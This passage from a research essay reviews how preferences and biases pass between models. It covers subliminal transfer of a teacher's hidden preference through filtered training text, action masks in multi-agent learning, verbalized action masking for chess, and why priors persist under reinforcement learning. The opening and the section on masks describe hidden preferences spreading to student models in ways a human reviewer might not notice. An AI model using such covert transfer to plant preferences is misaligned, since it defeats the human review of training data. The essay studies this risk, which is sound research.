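*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes that ordinary text transfers preferences between model families more easily than numbers do. Readable hints may partly explain this in at least one such dataset. A teacher model fond of Catholicism answered everyday questions, and a filter removed open references to the religion. Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 still contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". A student trained on more strictly filtered answers named Catholicism about half as often, though the team trained only one student for each comparison.

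### Why a mask doesn't work in the same way

The result doesn't carry over directly to a traffic light or a stock manager that trains under a mask, because the language model and the learner don't have a common starting point. GPT-4 and a newly created policy network have different weights, inputs and outputs, which makes them less alike than the pair of digit networks that showed no transfer. The policy network's small size is not the obstacle, since the digit network had only one hidden layer.

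The training signal differs too. In subliminal learning, the student imitates the teacher's outputs, while a learner under a mask learns from the rewards for its own actions.

LAMARL and InstructRL come closer because they pull the learner towards suggested actions. But any tendency their learners copy is present in the suggestions, where a person can look for it. A mask like eSpark's can still pass on a bias, but a person can also read the rule behind the mask.

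The risk is greater if the guide and learners are language models built from the same base model. Learners that train to reproduce the guide's example plans could also acquire an unrelated preference of the guide, and a person reading the plans might not notice it. None of these studies tested a team, so this is an inference from experiments with one teacher and one student.

### Listing the allowed moves in the prompt

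Masks can also help language models explore. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to play chess with a method called Verbalized Action Masking. The prompt gives the position, all the legal moves and a list of allowed moves. The model samples eight answers. If none is the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish, the program removes the moves already tried from the allowed list and prompts the model again, for up to four rounds in total. The model receives a fixed penalty for choosing a move outside the allowed list.

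The reason for deleting moves lies in GRPO, which in this version scores each answer by

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation

If all eight answers are the same move, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Suppose a model gives the best move a probability of 1% and three other moves a combined 90%. Eight samples then include the best move 8% of the time. If the program removes those three moves and the relative probabilities of the rest stay the same, the best move's probability rises to 10%, and eight samples include it 57% of the time.

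Models trained this way solved more of 10,000 test puzzles than models trained with ordinary GRPO, with the same number of sampled answers. The version with three billion parameters outperformed a seven-billion-parameter model trained the ordinary way. Both sizes also made smaller errors in full games. Zhang and colleagues did not directly report how many different moves the models tried, but the improvement fits their explanation that wider exploration helps.

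These masks exclude moves the model has already tried, whereas eSpark's exclude actions that GPT-4 considers unwise. The program also stops as soon as the model finds the engine's best move, so it never excludes that move. This protection requires a reliable evaluation of every move, which traffic control and stock management lack. The prompt oddly describes the list as a selection of promising moves, although after the first round it contains the moves that the model passed over.

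### When a prior is likely to persist

Whether a prior lasts depends most clearly on how much it reduces reward. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and under some simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the successful policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer half the time, correct answer X 40% of the time and correct answer Y 10% of the time. The closest policy that is always correct chooses X 80% of the time and Y 20%. The four-to-one ratio survives, as it would under a KL penalty, even without an explicit penalty.

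The proof treats each update as a complete reweighting of the answers. Small gradient steps on a simple policy's scores would strengthen the old preference for X, even though both answers earn the same reward. The average reward is 0.5, so the first step raises X's score in proportion to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and Y's in proportion to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Experiments support the general pattern. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning preserved performance on other tasks much better than supervised fine-tuning did. They attributed this to reinforcement learning training a model on its own answers, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion. A preference between equally rewarded conventions, like the hint codes in InstructRL, should therefore tend to survive in language-model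 learners. This is an inference, because the theorem and these experiments involve one learner at a time. In the social dilemmas, by contrast, greed earned each player more reward, and cooperation disappeared. Nobody varied the size of the reward difference there, so we can only infer how large it must be to overcome a given prior.

How much the learner explores also matters. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on ten slot machines for 50 turns. The smallest model tried about four of the machines, and the larger ones tried six or seven. Reinforcement learning raised the smallest model's coverage to about half of the machines, and adding an extra point for each untried machine raised it to about 70%.

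The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if its reward was low. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, training cut these choices from 70% to 35%, but the habit remained strong when there were many more. The experiments therefore support the claim that training and bonuses widen exploration and weaken a habit. It is an inference that low exploration would preserve other biases in the same way, such as the avoidance of badly named actions that Austin and colleagues observed.

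The relationship between teacher and learner matters when the learner imitates the teacher. The results from the digit networks and the Qwen and Llama students support this, although the Llama student still named cats a few percent of the time, so a shared base is not strictly required. It is unknown whether the relationship also matters when a guide only sets rewards or masks. An experiment could give a Qwen guide a hidden preference and have it provide identical masks to a team of Qwen learners and a team of Llama learners. If the preference appeared more often in the Qwen team, the base shared by the guide and that team would be a likely cause, provided that teams with an unbiased guide showed no such difference.
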